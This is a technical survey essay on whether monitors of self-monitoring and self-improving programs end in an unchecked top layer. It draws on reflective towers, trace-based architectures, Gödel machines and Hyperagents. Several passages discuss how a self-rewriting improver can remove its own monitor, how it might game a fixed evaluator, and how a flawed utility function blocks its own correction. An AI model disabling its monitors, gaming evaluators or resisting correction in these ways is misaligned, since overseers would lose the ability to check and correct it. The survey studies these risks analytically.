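A monitor could use the same mechanism. Suppose M, the robot's loop monitor, is a reflective procedure that P calls each time it chooses a route. M receives P's continuation, "drive this route, then plan the next one", and can replace it with "call a worker" if the same route has come up three times. Unlike the reflective layer in Singh's EM-ONE, which repairs a procedure for the next time it runs, M can redirect a computation that is already under way. Code at level 2 could treat M in the same way, because a reflective call from M turns M's environment, which includes its threshold, into data. According to *Procedural Reflection*, true reflection requires that any procedure that works on descriptions of a process can itself be described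 and reviewed, to any depth.

### How a finite machine provides endless levels

No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but 3-Lisp doesn't require this. Unless a user has intervened, every level from 1 upwards runs the same standard code. Running a program through one more copy of the standard interpreter gives the same result as running it directly, only more slowly. The machine can therefore skip every level where nothing unusual happens. According to *Procedural Reflection*, the regress is harmless because it contains only a finite amount of information.

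A level-shifting processor manages this. Most of the time it runs level 0 directly, without creating the levels above. When level 0 calls a reflective procedure, the processor creates level 1 by constructing the environment and continuation that would exist if an interpreter at level 1 had been running all along. It then runs the reflective procedure directly, still without creating level 2 or anything above it. When the code at level 1 goes back to the standard interpreter's work, the processor returns to running level 0 directly.

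According to the manual, dropping down is the harder part to get right. For example, the code at level 1 may have changed a variable's value and altered the continuation so that a procedure no longer returns to its caller. The processor must then resume the computation that the altered data describe, rather than the one that was interrupted.

Level 2 can start an hour late because, if undisturbed, it would be in the same state after an hour of running as at the start. Smith ensures this by writing the standard interpreter so that whenever one of its main procedures calls another, the call is the first procedure's last step. All the unfinished work is then in the continuation that the interpreter passes along for the level below. Otherwise, level 2 might have built up unfinished work of its own during that hour, which the processor would now have to reconstruct. According to Smith, a full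 level-shifting processor takes about 50 lines of 2-Lisp.

Mitchell Wand and Daniel Friedman's *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (1986) describes the tower without using reflection. It represents the upper levels as an endless list of waiting continuations, one for each level, but a computation that finishes can use only the first few.

### Compiling the levels away

The machine cannot leave out a level that a user has changed, and each changed level multiplies the running time. If an interpreter takes 50 steps to carry out one step of the program below it, two such levels make a program 2,500 times slower and three make it 125,000 times slower.

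Much of this work is repetitive. Each time an interpreter reaches "count + 1", it has to recognise an addition and look up what "count" refers to before it can add. The recognition depends only on the program's text, so a compiler can do it once in advance and leave a short instruction that just adds. If somebody has changed level 1 to log every addition too, the compiler can produce code that adds and logs. Nada Amin and Tiark Rompf extended this to whole towers in *Collapsing Towers of Interpreters* (2018). Their method compiles a stack of interpreters, including ones that users have modified, into a single program. In Purple, their reflective language, users can change how the language works and then recompile their programs to match.

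This would let M run with little computation, but M would no longer be a separate component. Its check would be a few instructions in the middle of P's code, so a fault that damaged that part of memory could disable both the planner and its monitor.

### Does the tower end the monitor regress?

Suppose M runs at level 1, and its threshold has changed from 3 to 4,099. Level 2 is the standard interpreter, which runs M's code correctly. It looks up the threshold, finds 4,099 and compares it with the count. Level 2 maintains the environment that holds the wrong number, but nothing at that level compares it with the right one. The tower provides a place for a check on M, but an engineer still has to write it.

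If an engineer writes one, it becomes the highest monitor in the robot, and level 3 will run it without checking it, just as level 2 ran M. The tower's infinitely many interpreters run programs without monitoring them, so the robot ends up with a fixed top layer however many checks the engineers write. Unlike with an ordinary stack, though, they can always add a check above that layer without redesigning the system.

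A designer might try to get around this by putting a check into the standard code, so that every level checks the one below. But the machine could then no longer leave out the upper levels. It can skip a standard level only because the outcome is predictable, and now each step that P took would set off an endless series of checks. To get anything done, the machine would have to skip all the checks above some level and assume that they would have found no fault, which is what they were supposed to test. And since every level would run the same code, a mistake in it would be a common-cause failure that affected all of them.

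Timing is also a problem. Malenfant, in *An Asynchronous Reflection Model for Object-oriented Distributed Reactive Systems* (2006), points out that in 3-Lisp and most of its descendants, only one level runs at any moment, and the meta-level runs only when the level below calls it. If P gets stuck in a calculation that never makes a reflective call, M never runs. A level created on demand uses no computing resources until a program needs it, but it also does no monitoring until then.

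Engineers can partly solve this by changing the interpreter at level 1 so that it runs M's check between P's steps, whether or not P calls for it. The robot then has to run level 1 all the time, or compile it into P.

Malenfant, who worked on robots made of many small modules, prefers to separate the levels. In his design, the meta-level runs alongside the object level, receives reports of events from it and from sensors, and can act without being prompted. It reacts more slowly and works from an incomplete model. He warns that a system that keeps adapting to rapid changes may end up doing nothing but adapt. This design may well monitor a robot better, but each of its levels is a process that uses real computing time. The limits on an ordinary stack therefore apply again, and no machine could run an endless series of such levels.

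### What lies outside the tower

Even if engineers wrote a check for every level that a program used, the tower would still depend on the level-shifting processor, which is not one of its levels. The processor creates the levels and carries changes back down. Suppose it has a bug and sometimes resumes the old continuation after M has replaced it. P would then drive the blocked route for a fourth time. A check at level 2 could confirm that M counted correctly and supplied the right replacement, because M did both. The fault is in the causal connection between the levels, which the processor maintains.

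Programs in the tower can't inspect basic operations either. When the standard interpreter has to add two numbers, it simply uses addition, which the interpreter one level up must then carry out in the same way. Smith jokes that every addition travels to the top of the tower, where a god in the machine performs it and sends the answer back down. In a real computer, the built-in program or the hardware does the addition. If that program or hardware compares numbers incorrectly, M's comparison of the count with the threshold will be faulty, and so will any comparison made by a check on M. Adding more levels doesn't help, because no level breaks the comparison down into simpler steps that a program could inspect.

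Smith acknowledges a related limit. The designer of a reflective language chooses which parts of the process to turn into data. 3-Lisp turns the environment and the continuation into data, but whatever drives the computation stays hidden. If the interpreter did not represent the continuation explicitly, reflective procedures could not change what happens next, and M could not redirect P. The tower therefore gives a program access to every level, but only to the aspects of each level that the designer chose to expose.

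These hidden parts are all unmonitored layers. They would matter less if engineers could check them thoroughly before deploying the robot, and 50 lines is not much to check. But the engineers would then be relying on a trusted kernel rather than on the endless levels above P.

### The price of unlimited access

The access that lets a monitor correct a program also lets the program interfere with its monitor. Another of Smith's short examples is a reflective procedure called "quit", which ends the computation by discarding the continuation. Suppose the engineers have put M's check in P's continuation, to run after planning and before driving. A stray call to quit in P's code would discard the check along with the rest of the continuation. Amin notes that in 3-Lisp and the towers that followed it, the parts of the interpreter were ordinary entries that a program could change from within. A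 bug in P could therefore change the rules by which level 1 runs P.

Reflective procedures also make it hard to predict what a program will do. Programmers constantly replace expressions with equal ones, such as 1 + 2 with 3, and expect nothing important to change. An engineer verifying M might simplify its test in the same way. This substitution can fail with a reflective procedure, which receives the expressions in the call before they are evaluated. In 3-Lisp, for example, a user can write a procedure that returns the expression it was given. It returns an unevaluated sum for 1 + 2 but a numeral for 3, so swapping one for the other changes the result.

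Wand's *The Theory of Fexprs Is Trivial* (1998) shows how far this damage goes. A fexpr is a procedure that receives its arguments as unevaluated expressions. In the setting Wand studied, as Amin summarises the result, unrestricted access to the meta-level leaves alpha-equivalence as the only kind of equation that holds. Two programs are alpha-equivalent if they differ only in the names of their local variables, so a procedure that doubles x is equivalent to one that doubles y. Any other replacement can change the behaviour of some program that contains it. Even alpha-equivalence can fail in 3-Lisp, because a program can read the bodies of the two procedures and distinguish x + x from y + y.

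Wand's result is about replacements that are safe in every possible program. If the engineers can show that no reflective code in their robot ever touches M, they can still reason about M in the usual way. But they would have to show this for all of the robot's code, including any code it loads later, before they could simplify any line of the monitor.

Amin writes that the field retreated to more limited ways for programs to work on programs, which she blames on a lack of practical ways to check changes. She proposes a tower that accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that a small checker approves. Without some such restriction, giving the robot's programs freer access to M makes it easier to inspect and repair M while the robot is running, but harder to prove beforehand that M will work.

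## A shared record that the monitor also writes to

A designer can use the same monitor twice instead of adding another level. Every part of the system, including the monitor, writes its steps into a single trace in a common format, and the monitor reads that trace at intervals. On each pass, the data therefore include the monitor's own steps from the previous pass. This design gives up claim 2, that no component monitors itself.

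In the warehouse robot, P might write "10:02, P, chose route 7", and M might write "10:02, M, counted route 7 twice, threshold 3, no stop". M can read its own entry as easily as P's, so it needs no extra level to examine its own work. Several research systems come close to this design, but none has a monitor that reads its own entries.

### A language that records its own steps

*A Substrate for Accountable Layered Systems* (Morgan, 2013), an MIT doctoral thesis, describes a programming language with the recording built in. The thesis continues Singh's attempt to build Minsky's layers. Singh's EM-ONE also kept a trace, but Morgan moved the recording into the virtual machine, the program that runs all the others, so anyone who writes a planner or a monitor gets the trace without extra work. Morgan promises audit trails for all processes, "including the processes that analyze audit trails".

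The virtual machine runs many tasks in parallel. Each task has a label that it passes on to any tasks it starts, and every piece of memory carries a reference to the task that created it. A program can therefore trace a change back to the task responsible, even if that task delegated part of its work.

When a task changes an object under observation, the machine writes an event. The event records the time, the object, the property that changed, the value, and whether the change added or removed that value. Replacing a planner's goal takes two events, a removal and an addition. Events have the same format whether they record a planner's goal or the position of a block on a table.

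The Funk2 language keeps track of everything it does, according to *Funk2*, its MIT Media Lab project page. The thesis describes a more selective record. Even a trace limited to certain groups of tasks produces millions of events a second, so the machine writes no events for an object until a task subscribes to them. Once every subscriber has processed an event, the machine discards it.

### How one layer reads the record of another

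Morgan used this language to build a five-layer program that stacks blocks in a simulated world. The lowest two layers operate a robot gripper. The deliberative layer plans the gripper's actions, the reflective layer controls the deliberative layer, and a super-reflective layer controls the reflective one.

Each of the upper three layers receives two streams of events from the layer beneath it. One lists every change in the lower layer's knowledge, and the other lists when each of its procedures started and finished. The upper layer uses the first stream to rebuild a copy of that knowledge, and the second to work out what the knowledge was before and after a procedure ran. It compares the actual change with the change it predicted, and revises its rules if the two differ.

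In Morgan's example, the program's goal is to have one block on top of another. The reflective layer has the deliberative layer try its most recently learned plan, which is to stack a cube on a pyramid. The cube slides off. The deliberative layer learns that a cube dropped on a pyramid ends up on the table, and the reflective layer learns that starting with the newest plan leads to failure when the deliberative layer has these goals. Next time the reflective layer starts with the oldest plan, which puts a pyramid on a cube, and this works. Morgan concedes that the deliberative layer would eventually have found the right plan by trying them all, so reflection saved some searching but was not essential.

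The three planning layers share one design, and Morgan argues that a designer could add any number of them, with running time growing at most linearly with the number of layers. But each layer reads only the one below it, so even with a shared record, the program has a fixed top layer, the super-reflective layer, that no other layer reads. The machine could record what that layer does, but this program has no higher layer to subscribe to that record.

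### What it costs to read one's own entries

Morgan's machine is designed so that a task can receive another task's events without receiving its own. This rules out the obvious remedy of letting the top layer subscribe to its own events. Doing so would cause "an infinite regress, halting the system", because reading an event takes several steps and each step produces another event for the task to read, so the task would never return to its other work.

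This argument assumes that the monitor records every step it takes. If it records few enough of them, the series comes to an end. As an illustration, suppose that inspecting one entry creates r new entries on average. Starting from N entries, the monitor creates rN entries by reading them, then r²N by reading those, and so on. When r is below 1, the total is

N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r)

| New entries per entry read (r) | Total, starting from 1,000 entries |
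|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,250 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

At r = 0.2, the first 1,000 entries lead to 200 more, then 40, then 8, and the total levels off at 1,250. At r = 1, M would finish each pass with another 1,000 entries to read.

The growth also matters while P keeps working. If P writes 1,000 entries an hour and r is 0.2, M must be able to read 1,250 an hour to keep up. A monitor that could read only 1,100 an hour would keep up with P's entries alone, but if it also had to read its own, its backlog would grow by 120 entries an hour.

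Recording every step puts r far above 1. Suppose M takes five steps to process an entry: it fetches the entry, identifies who wrote it, finds the route, updates the count and compares the count with the threshold. If M records all five, r is 5, so 1,000 entries lead to 5,000 more, which lead to another 25,000. M can reduce r to 0.2 by sampling or summarising, but both methods lose information.

With sampling, M records one step in 25. A lasting fault still shows up quickly. M takes 5,000 steps to read 1,000 entries and records about 200 of those steps, including about 40 comparisons with the threshold. But a fault that affects a single step has only a 4 per cent chance of appearing in the trace. The sample has to be random. If M recorded every 25th step, it would always record the same one of its five kinds of step, and it might never record a comparison.

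With summaries, M writes one entry for every five it reads, such as "read 5 entries, highest count 2, no stop". The summary covers all of M's work but leaves out the threshold, so M could not use it to find the flipped bit. A designer has to choose what goes into the summary before knowing what will go wrong.

Morgan's layers face this choice whenever they read the layer below. Searching for every possible pattern would take far too long, so they look only for two properties of one object, or for one relation between two objects that each have one property. "A cube to the left of the gripper" fits the second pattern. An arch is too complex for either. The reflective layer has the same limits, although its objects are plans and planners rather than blocks. If a planning fault shows only in how several plans, goals and failures fit together, the reflective layer may be unable to describe it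 even after receiving every event involved.

### Expectations about thinking in MIDCA

A trace is of little use to a monitor that has no idea what a healthy one looks like. Michael Cox, one of the readers of Morgan's thesis, has worked on this problem with an architecture called MIDCA. Its trace is declarative, which means that the program can reason about the trace as it would about any other data. Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Metacognition*, define it as an alternating series of mental states and mental actions:

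s₀, α₁, s₁, α₂, s₂, …, αₙ, sₙ

Each state s holds seven items, including the current goal, the current plan and any explanations the agent has found. Each action α is one of eight kinds of step, such as perceiving, explaining or planning. An expectation covers a state, the action that follows it and the next state. For example, the agent should have a goal before planning and a plan afterwards. At the end of each phase of ordinary thinking, MIDCA runs a full metacognitive cycle that compares the trace with these expectations.

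Cox and colleagues tested MIDCA on a simulated gardener that must kill invasive plants with herbicide while preserving native ones. The gardener does not know that the spray also kills plants in neighbouring squares. When it sprays a weed, the native plant beside the weed dies. The object level detects the loss but cannot explain it, which violates an expectation about thinking. The meta-level then retrieves a matching stored pattern and infers that, because the gardener had sprayed and nobody else was nearby, its knowledge of spraying must be incomplete. The gardener sets a goal of learning about spraying, works out a rule from its failures, and edits its own description of the action.

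The expectation about planning required only that planning produce a plan, so a bad plan satisfied it and the original mistake went undetected. The expectation about explaining has a similar weakness. If the gardener had wrongly blamed a passer-by for the dead plant, it would have had an explanation, and the meta-level would have found nothing wrong.

Each of the two experiments used 2,000 randomly generated gardens with between 1 and 20 goals. In both, the learning gardener achieved a larger share of its goals than a standard planner. Its lead was wider when native plants made up 75 per cent of the total rather than 60 per cent, because natives then grew next to weeds more often. But the standard planner had neither metacognition nor learning, so the results don't show how much the trace contributed. A gardener that revised its description of spraying after every dead plant might have done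 as well. Cox and colleagues consider a comparison with non-metacognitive learning problematic, because they regard deliberate, goal-driven learning as a form of metacognition.

All eight kinds of mental action belong to the object level, so the metacognitive cycle does not appear in the trace it reads. If the stored pattern identified the wrong cause, the trace would not record how that happened.

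### Two cycles in CARINA

A second metacognitive cycle might seem to fill this gap. *The Double Metareasoning Cycle in the CARINA Metacognitive Architecture* (Caro, Madera-Doval and colleagues) describes an agent with two parallel cycles, one that monitors its reasoning and one that monitors how it stores and retrieves memories. For each reasoning task, the meta-level keeps a profile with the start and end times, the input and output, and a trace of the steps. A sensor compares the profile with what the agent expected.

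However, both cycles monitor the object level, each covering a different subject, and neither checks the other. Kennedy's agents keep traces of the rules they apply, including those for monitoring, but other agents read these traces.

To test CARINA, Caro and colleagues had it match 15 students' answers about problems in their communities to the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals. The two cycles found a reasoning failure and the memory failure that had caused it. A student had used the Spanish word "ratero", meaning thief, which the agent's memory did not link to any of the goals. The memory cycle recommended a deeper search, which found a synonym linked to goal 16, on peace, justice and strong institutions, so the agent could then classify the answer.

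Caro and colleagues conclude that two separate cycles perform better than a single combined one, but they report no run with a single cycle. Their test shows that two cycles can work side by side and that one repair succeeded, but a single cycle with access to the same synonym search might have made the same repair.

### The wrong threshold on the next pass

Suppose the engineers go further than these systems and have M read its own entries, with r safely below 1. M's threshold flips from 3 to 4,099 between two passes. P then chooses the same blocked route for the third time, and M writes "route 7, count 3, threshold 4,099, no stop". M reads this entry on the next pass, and whether it detects the fault depends on the expectation it applies.

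One might expect M to send a stop whenever the count reaches the threshold. The entry passes because 3 is less than 4,099.

A better expectation is that the threshold stays the same unless an engineer changes it. M finds earlier entries with a threshold of 3, a later one with 4,099, and no entry from an engineer in between. It resets the threshold to 3 and stops P one pass late, but the robot has repaired its monitor without a second one.

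This requires an entry from before the fault. A stream like Morgan's, which discards events after use, might no longer hold one. M would then have to keep the last good value somewhere, and that memory can fail too.

Reading its own entries also lets M detect some failures of the record. M writes something on every pass, so it should always find at least that entry on the next pass. If it finds none, either the writing or the reading has failed. The original M could not tell a broken record from a planner with nothing to do.

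But M cannot detect a fault in the routine it uses for all its tests. Suppose the flipped bit damages that routine instead of changing the threshold, so that every test returns "normal". M then passes both P's loop and its own entries. The trace fills up with lines such as "route 7, count 57, threshold 3, normal". An engineer who read one of these lines would see the fault at once, but M would pass it however many times it checked.

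The engineers could write a separate routine to check M's entries. It would catch the damaged one, but it would effectively be a second monitor.

### Always one pass behind

M reads only what it has already done, so its latest pass is always unexamined. If M runs every five minutes, a fault that appears just after a pass can go uncorrected for almost ten minutes, because the next pass writes the bad entry and the one after that finds it.

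The delay is often acceptable for lasting faults, since a wrong threshold will still be wrong five minutes later. Morgan's design allows a delay so that slow learning does not hold up quick action. The upper layers work on buffered copies of the knowledge below, which may lag behind the original. Activity usually comes in bursts, so the copies can catch up in the pauses.

MIDCA keeps the delay much shorter by running its metacognitive cycle after every phase, but this pauses ordinary thinking each time. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that an agent under severe time pressure may do better to put its effort into the task itself.

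Even a short delay is too long when one bad decision causes the damage. If the robot drives off a loading dock, the next pass can only record the reason, and only if M survives the fall. It is worse if M crashes, because M needs another pass to detect an error in the last one. A separate monitor reading the same trace would also detect errors only after they happened, but it would still be running after M had stopped.

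### The code behind the record

All of M's information about itself passes through the code that writes and reads the trace, and the trace cannot show whether that code works correctly. If the recorder loses an entry, the remaining entries may look normal. Numbering the entries would reveal the gap, but it would not reveal that the recorder had written 3 when the threshold is 4,099. M would then find the expected value on every pass while P kept looping.

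That code can be far larger than Smith's level-shifting processor. Morgan's example programs use more than 30,000 lines in his own language, Funk2, on top of more than 150,000 lines of C. In his acknowledgements, he thanks a colleague for "being so good at finding critical bugs in Funk2".

Using one record for everything makes such bugs more dangerous. The common format lets M read its own entries as easily as P's, but it also makes every layer rely on the same recorder. A bug in the recorder can cause a common-cause failure by hiding a fault in the planner and a fault in the monitor at the same time.

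## Programs whose improver can edit itself

Some designers of self-improving programs argue that the regress disappears when the part that revises the system can also revise itself. An improver that can edit every line of a program, including its own, doesn't need a second improver to improve it.

When a program edits itself, it is revising, which in Nelson and Narens's terms is control rather than monitoring. Suppose the engineers give the warehouse robot an improver, R, which can rewrite the planner P, the loop monitor M and R itself. While shortening M's code, R could change the threshold from 3 to 4,099 without ever detecting that M had stopped working. A self-editing program is therefore a counterexample to claim 2, that no component monitors itself, only if its improver also detects its own faults.

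### Rewrites that need a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the most thorough design of this kind, a theoretical computer that may rewrite any of its software once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Utility is a score that the designer defines, such as the total reward over the machine's lifetime. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

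The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher works through short programs that propose rewrites and try to build proofs about them. These programs can add only three kinds of line to a proof: an axiom, a valid consequence of earlier lines, or a reading of the machine's own memory. When the last line of a proof has the following form, a checking routine hands control to the rewrite:

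expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of carrying on without the rewrite

The rewrite may then replace nearly everything, including the proof searcher. For example, it may be easy to prove that making part of the searcher twice as fast will save more than the short time the change takes. The proof only has to show which option is better, not the exact utility of either.

If the program doesn't rewrite itself now, it continues searching and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that rewriting now is better than continuing to search therefore covers every alternative the searcher might still find. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal for the given utility function, provided the axioms are consistent.

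He uses similar reasoning against the regress. The utility of a rewrite depends on all the later rewrites that it makes possible or prevents, so a proof about the first change also covers its effects on the improver, the improver's improver, and so on. In his words, the meta-levels are "collapsed into one". The machine may delete its proof searcher, for instance if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action for ever. Nothing would then check later changes, but the machine would first have had to prove that the deletion was worthwhile.

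### What has to be right before the first rewrite

The first proof relies on many assumptions that the machine has not proved. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the costs and rewards of actions, what the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function. The initial searcher and checking routine must also work as described. The machine can never rewrite some parts of its hardware, such as the clock.

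The machine may replace its axioms or its utility function, but only if it can prove from the old ones that the change is an improvement. A mistake in the utility function can therefore prevent its own correction. Suppose the designers reward the robot for metres driven when they meant to reward boxes delivered. A rewrite that made it count boxes would probably reduce the distance it drove, so the correction would be worse by the old utility function.

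Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. The guarantee also assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine generally cannot prove from those axioms.

Hardware faults are a more immediate problem. Suppose the axioms imply that a memory location holds 3, but a bit has flipped and the machine reads 4,099. If both values enter a proof, the proof contains a contradiction. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the program could prove that a ruinous rewrite raises utility, and the fault would have disabled the safeguard without triggering a warning.

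Schmidhuber acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors and suggests axioms that give probabilities instead of certainties. An unexpected reading would then be unlikely but not contradictory. The machine might then prove that it should add a monitor for memory faults, but it would have to find this proof before a fault damaged the searcher. The Gödel machine strictly checks every proposed revision, but it may never add monitoring for its running parts.

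### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Hyperagents* that rewriting by proof remains impractical. Some of them had earlier worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a coding agent, a language model with tools for editing software. The agent edits a copy of its own code. The system tests the copy on programming tasks and, if it runs, adds it to an archive from which later revisions can start.

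However, the agent cannot edit the step that directs these revisions. In that step, a language model is given the agent's code and the log of a task the agent attempted, and proposes one plan to improve the agent. The design also relies on the agent getting better at revising itself as it gets better at its tasks. This is plausible when the tasks involve programming, but learning to write better poems would not teach an agent to edit code.

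Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed improver limits how far the rest of the system can improve, and that adding a "meta-meta system" to improve the improver only moves the problem up a level. This regress differs from the monitor regress because a poorly designed improver can hold the system back even when it works exactly as designed and there is nothing for a monitor to detect.

Their solution is the hyperagent, a single Python program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both agents. The first version is deliberately crude. Its task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the answer. Its meta agent receives the locations of the code and past test results, along with an instruction to modify any part of the code.

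In each round, the system picks one or more parents from the archive. Each parent's meta agent produces a modified child, the system tests the child, and any child that runs joins the archive. The parent stays there unchanged, so a disastrous edit ruins one copy and leaves the original intact. The chance of being picked as a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

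The midpoint is the average of the three best scores in the archive. If the midpoint is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.6 and has four children has a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 0.4 and has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the system picks it slightly more often. This keeps the search from concentrating on one early success.

### What the hyperagents learned

Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents in four domains, with five runs of each method. In coding, the agents changed software to match a description. In paper review, they predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. In robotics, they wrote the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and their final test was to write rewards that made the robot raise its body as high as possible, which works best if it jumps. The researchers reserved the fourth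 domain, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems, for a transfer test.

In coding, the hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine, designed for coding, had gone from 0.142 to 0.307. The differences were much larger in the other two domains, where the median scores on the final tests were as follows:

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
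|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent, before any revision | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each domain | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent kept fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Solutions written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The two reduced versions of hyperagents are ablations, each with one feature removed to measure its effect. Both did significantly worse than the full system, which supports the view that the editable improver and the archive both help.

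But the zeros exaggerate the difference. Paper review is a choice between accept and reject, so guessing would get about half the answers right. The first hyperagent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, and the zeros further down the column probably have the same cause. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning the format. The comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose fixed improver people had adapted to each task, is more informative. The full system, whose improver is editable, did about as well, and its lead was not statistically significant.

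The transfer test comes closer to measuring the improver itself. The researchers took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a mathematics grader. The best graders started from zero and reached a median score of 0.630, close to the 0.670 of a grader people had built for the task, so the gain goes well beyond formatting. Neither the original meta agent nor those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced any improvement in the same number of rounds.

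Transferring only the meta agent produced a gain of 0.620, almost all of the benefit, whereas transferring only the task agent produced a gain of 0.100. The advantage was mostly speed. When hyperagents could revise everything for 200 rounds, those with the transferred start reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant.

The meta agents had learned to do some monitoring. They wrote code to record each generation's scores and kept notes on which changes had helped. One hyperagent noted that generation 66 accepted 94 per cent of papers and that its accuracy was only 52 per cent, down from 61 per cent two generations earlier. It attributed this to an over-correction in generation 65, which it tried to reverse in the next revision. The meta agents also added a warning for when nearly all the predictions were the same. In one case this detected a reviewer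 that accepted 99 per cent of papers, and accuracy rose from 49 to 63 per cent after the correction.

These programs detected that one of their own revisions had made things worse, which is a form of self-monitoring. But the new monitors are ordinary lines in the editable program, so a later revision can break or delete them. The accuracy figures in the notes came from a test that the programs could not edit.

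### The parts outside the program

An appendix to *Hyperagents* lists what the program cannot change: the language model, the evaluator, the task data, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for selecting parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed for safety, to prevent the program from gaming its tests, and to make the runs comparable. They add that every real system keeps something fixed, and that theirs only expands what the program can change.

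Some weaknesses may survive every revision because the language model is fixed. The meta agent can rewrite its own instructions but not the model that carries them out, and it relies on that model to identify what needs changing.

The evaluator has even more influence, because it determines which monitors survive. Suppose R revises the warehouse robot and keeps the versions that deliver the most boxes in a simulated warehouse where no aisle is blocked. M never helps there, and it sometimes stops P from scanning labels at five heights in the same aisle. A version without M scores higher, so R keeps it. The robot then has no loop monitor when it starts work in a real warehouse, even though every step of the revision worked as designed.

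Such a loop also tests versions of the program, usually before anyone relies on them. If a bit later flips in the robot's memory, only a monitor in the running robot could detect the fault, because the stored source code is still correct and retesting it will not reveal the problem.

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the hyperagents rewrite a part of the system that had been fixed, the rule for selecting parents. The rule initially chose parents at random. In every run, the agents arrived at variants of a well-known method that adds a bonus for options the search has rarely tried. The average final score across paper review and robotics was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the rule the researchers had written. None of these differences was significant.

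The experiment also created a new way to fail, because the newest agent chose the parents whatever its own score. If its selection rule were faulty, it could choose bad parents for the next round, whereas the fixed rule would seldom have picked a bad agent. The evaluator stayed fixed, so the program still did not set the standard it was scored against.

### How much of the loop belongs to the agent

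A year before *Hyperagents*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argued in *Position* that most self-improving agents depend on fixed loops designed by people, which they call extrinsic metacognition. Metacognition is intrinsic when the agent itself assesses its abilities, decides what and how to learn, and judges whether the learning is working. People write the first version of any agent, so the distinction depends on who makes these decisions while the agent learns.

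One of their examples is STaR, a method that trains a language model on its own successful chains of reasoning. Its designers make almost all of these decisions. Another example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It keeps track of its skills and chooses what to learn next, but always learns in the same way.

Liu and van der Schaar expect a fixed loop to fail if the tasks change and its method no longer suits them. They also expect it to fail if the agent outgrows it, for instance by improving faster at producing answers than at checking them. They concede that the advantage of intrinsic metacognition still needs systematic study, and the hyperagent ablations provide a little of the evidence needed. By Liu and van der Schaar's definition, hyperagents decide for themselves how to improve and keep their own records of progress, but the measure of success is still extrinsic. Liu and van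 der Schaar might not object, since they favour dividing these functions between people and agents and warn that autonomous agents may learn to exploit their rewards.

### Evaluators that change

The next step is to let the evaluator change as well. In *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, Koch (2026) distinguishes three things a system might change: a rule it follows, the mechanism that changes its rules, and the criterion by which it judges a change. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its mechanism but keeps criteria that come from outside. Changing the criterion leads to what Koch calls the "evaluative lock". If the system accepts a new criterion because it satisfies the old one, the old one is still the final standard. If the system accepts it on the basis of some other criterion, that one needs its own justification.

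The Gödel machine takes the first option, since it uses its old utility function to evaluate the new one. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, take the second. Their system evolves agents together with the evaluators that score them, such as an agent that writes scientific papers and one that reviews them. This is useful for tasks that have no ready-made test. No program can determine whether a new paper is good, for example, but there are records of which papers human reviewers accepted.

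The search proceeds in stages called epochs. During an epoch, one frozen reviewer scores all the writers while rival reviewers develop. At the end of the epoch, the system tests the reviewers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers (here, past decisions to accept or reject papers). A rival replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on the anchor. The system then erases the old reviewer's scores, because they aren't comparable with the new reviewer's.

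This is monitoring as well as revision. The reviewer checks the writers, and the comparison with the anchor checks the reviewer. Iacob and colleagues also work out how much the check can miss. If every estimate of a reviewer's score on the anchor is within η of its true value, then

true score of the new reviewer ≥ true score of the old reviewer − 2η

If estimates are accurate to within 3 percentage points, a new reviewer could be up to 6 points worse than the one it replaced. A larger anchor would narrow this gap but would not correct mistakes in the anchor.

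The method did well where an independent test existed. In software engineering, agents that had evolved alongside a code reviewer passed 82.1 per cent of the tasks held back for the final test, compared with 75.0 per cent for a similar search with fixed evaluators. The results are harder to interpret where other evaluators did the final scoring. At about the same search cost, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted an average of 38.8 per cent of the new writer's papers, compared with 21.8 per cent of those from the fixed-evaluator search. But individual reviewers' acceptance rates for the new writer's papers ranged from 2 to 81 per cent. In mathematics, the best evolved proof writer scored 4.33 out of 7, ahead of a hand-built system at 4.07. Without the evolved grader on the panel, the evolved writer scored 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08.

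### What anchors the standard of success

Chen, Wang and Qu's 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, finds that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. It identifies the evaluator as the bottleneck in every kind of self-improvement it covers. The survey reserves the term "open-ended" for systems that also change their criteria and have no fixed anchor. The Red Queen Gödel Machine falls between the two kinds, because its evaluators change but its anchor and scoring code do not. The anchor and scoring code are the fixed top layer of its monitor regress.

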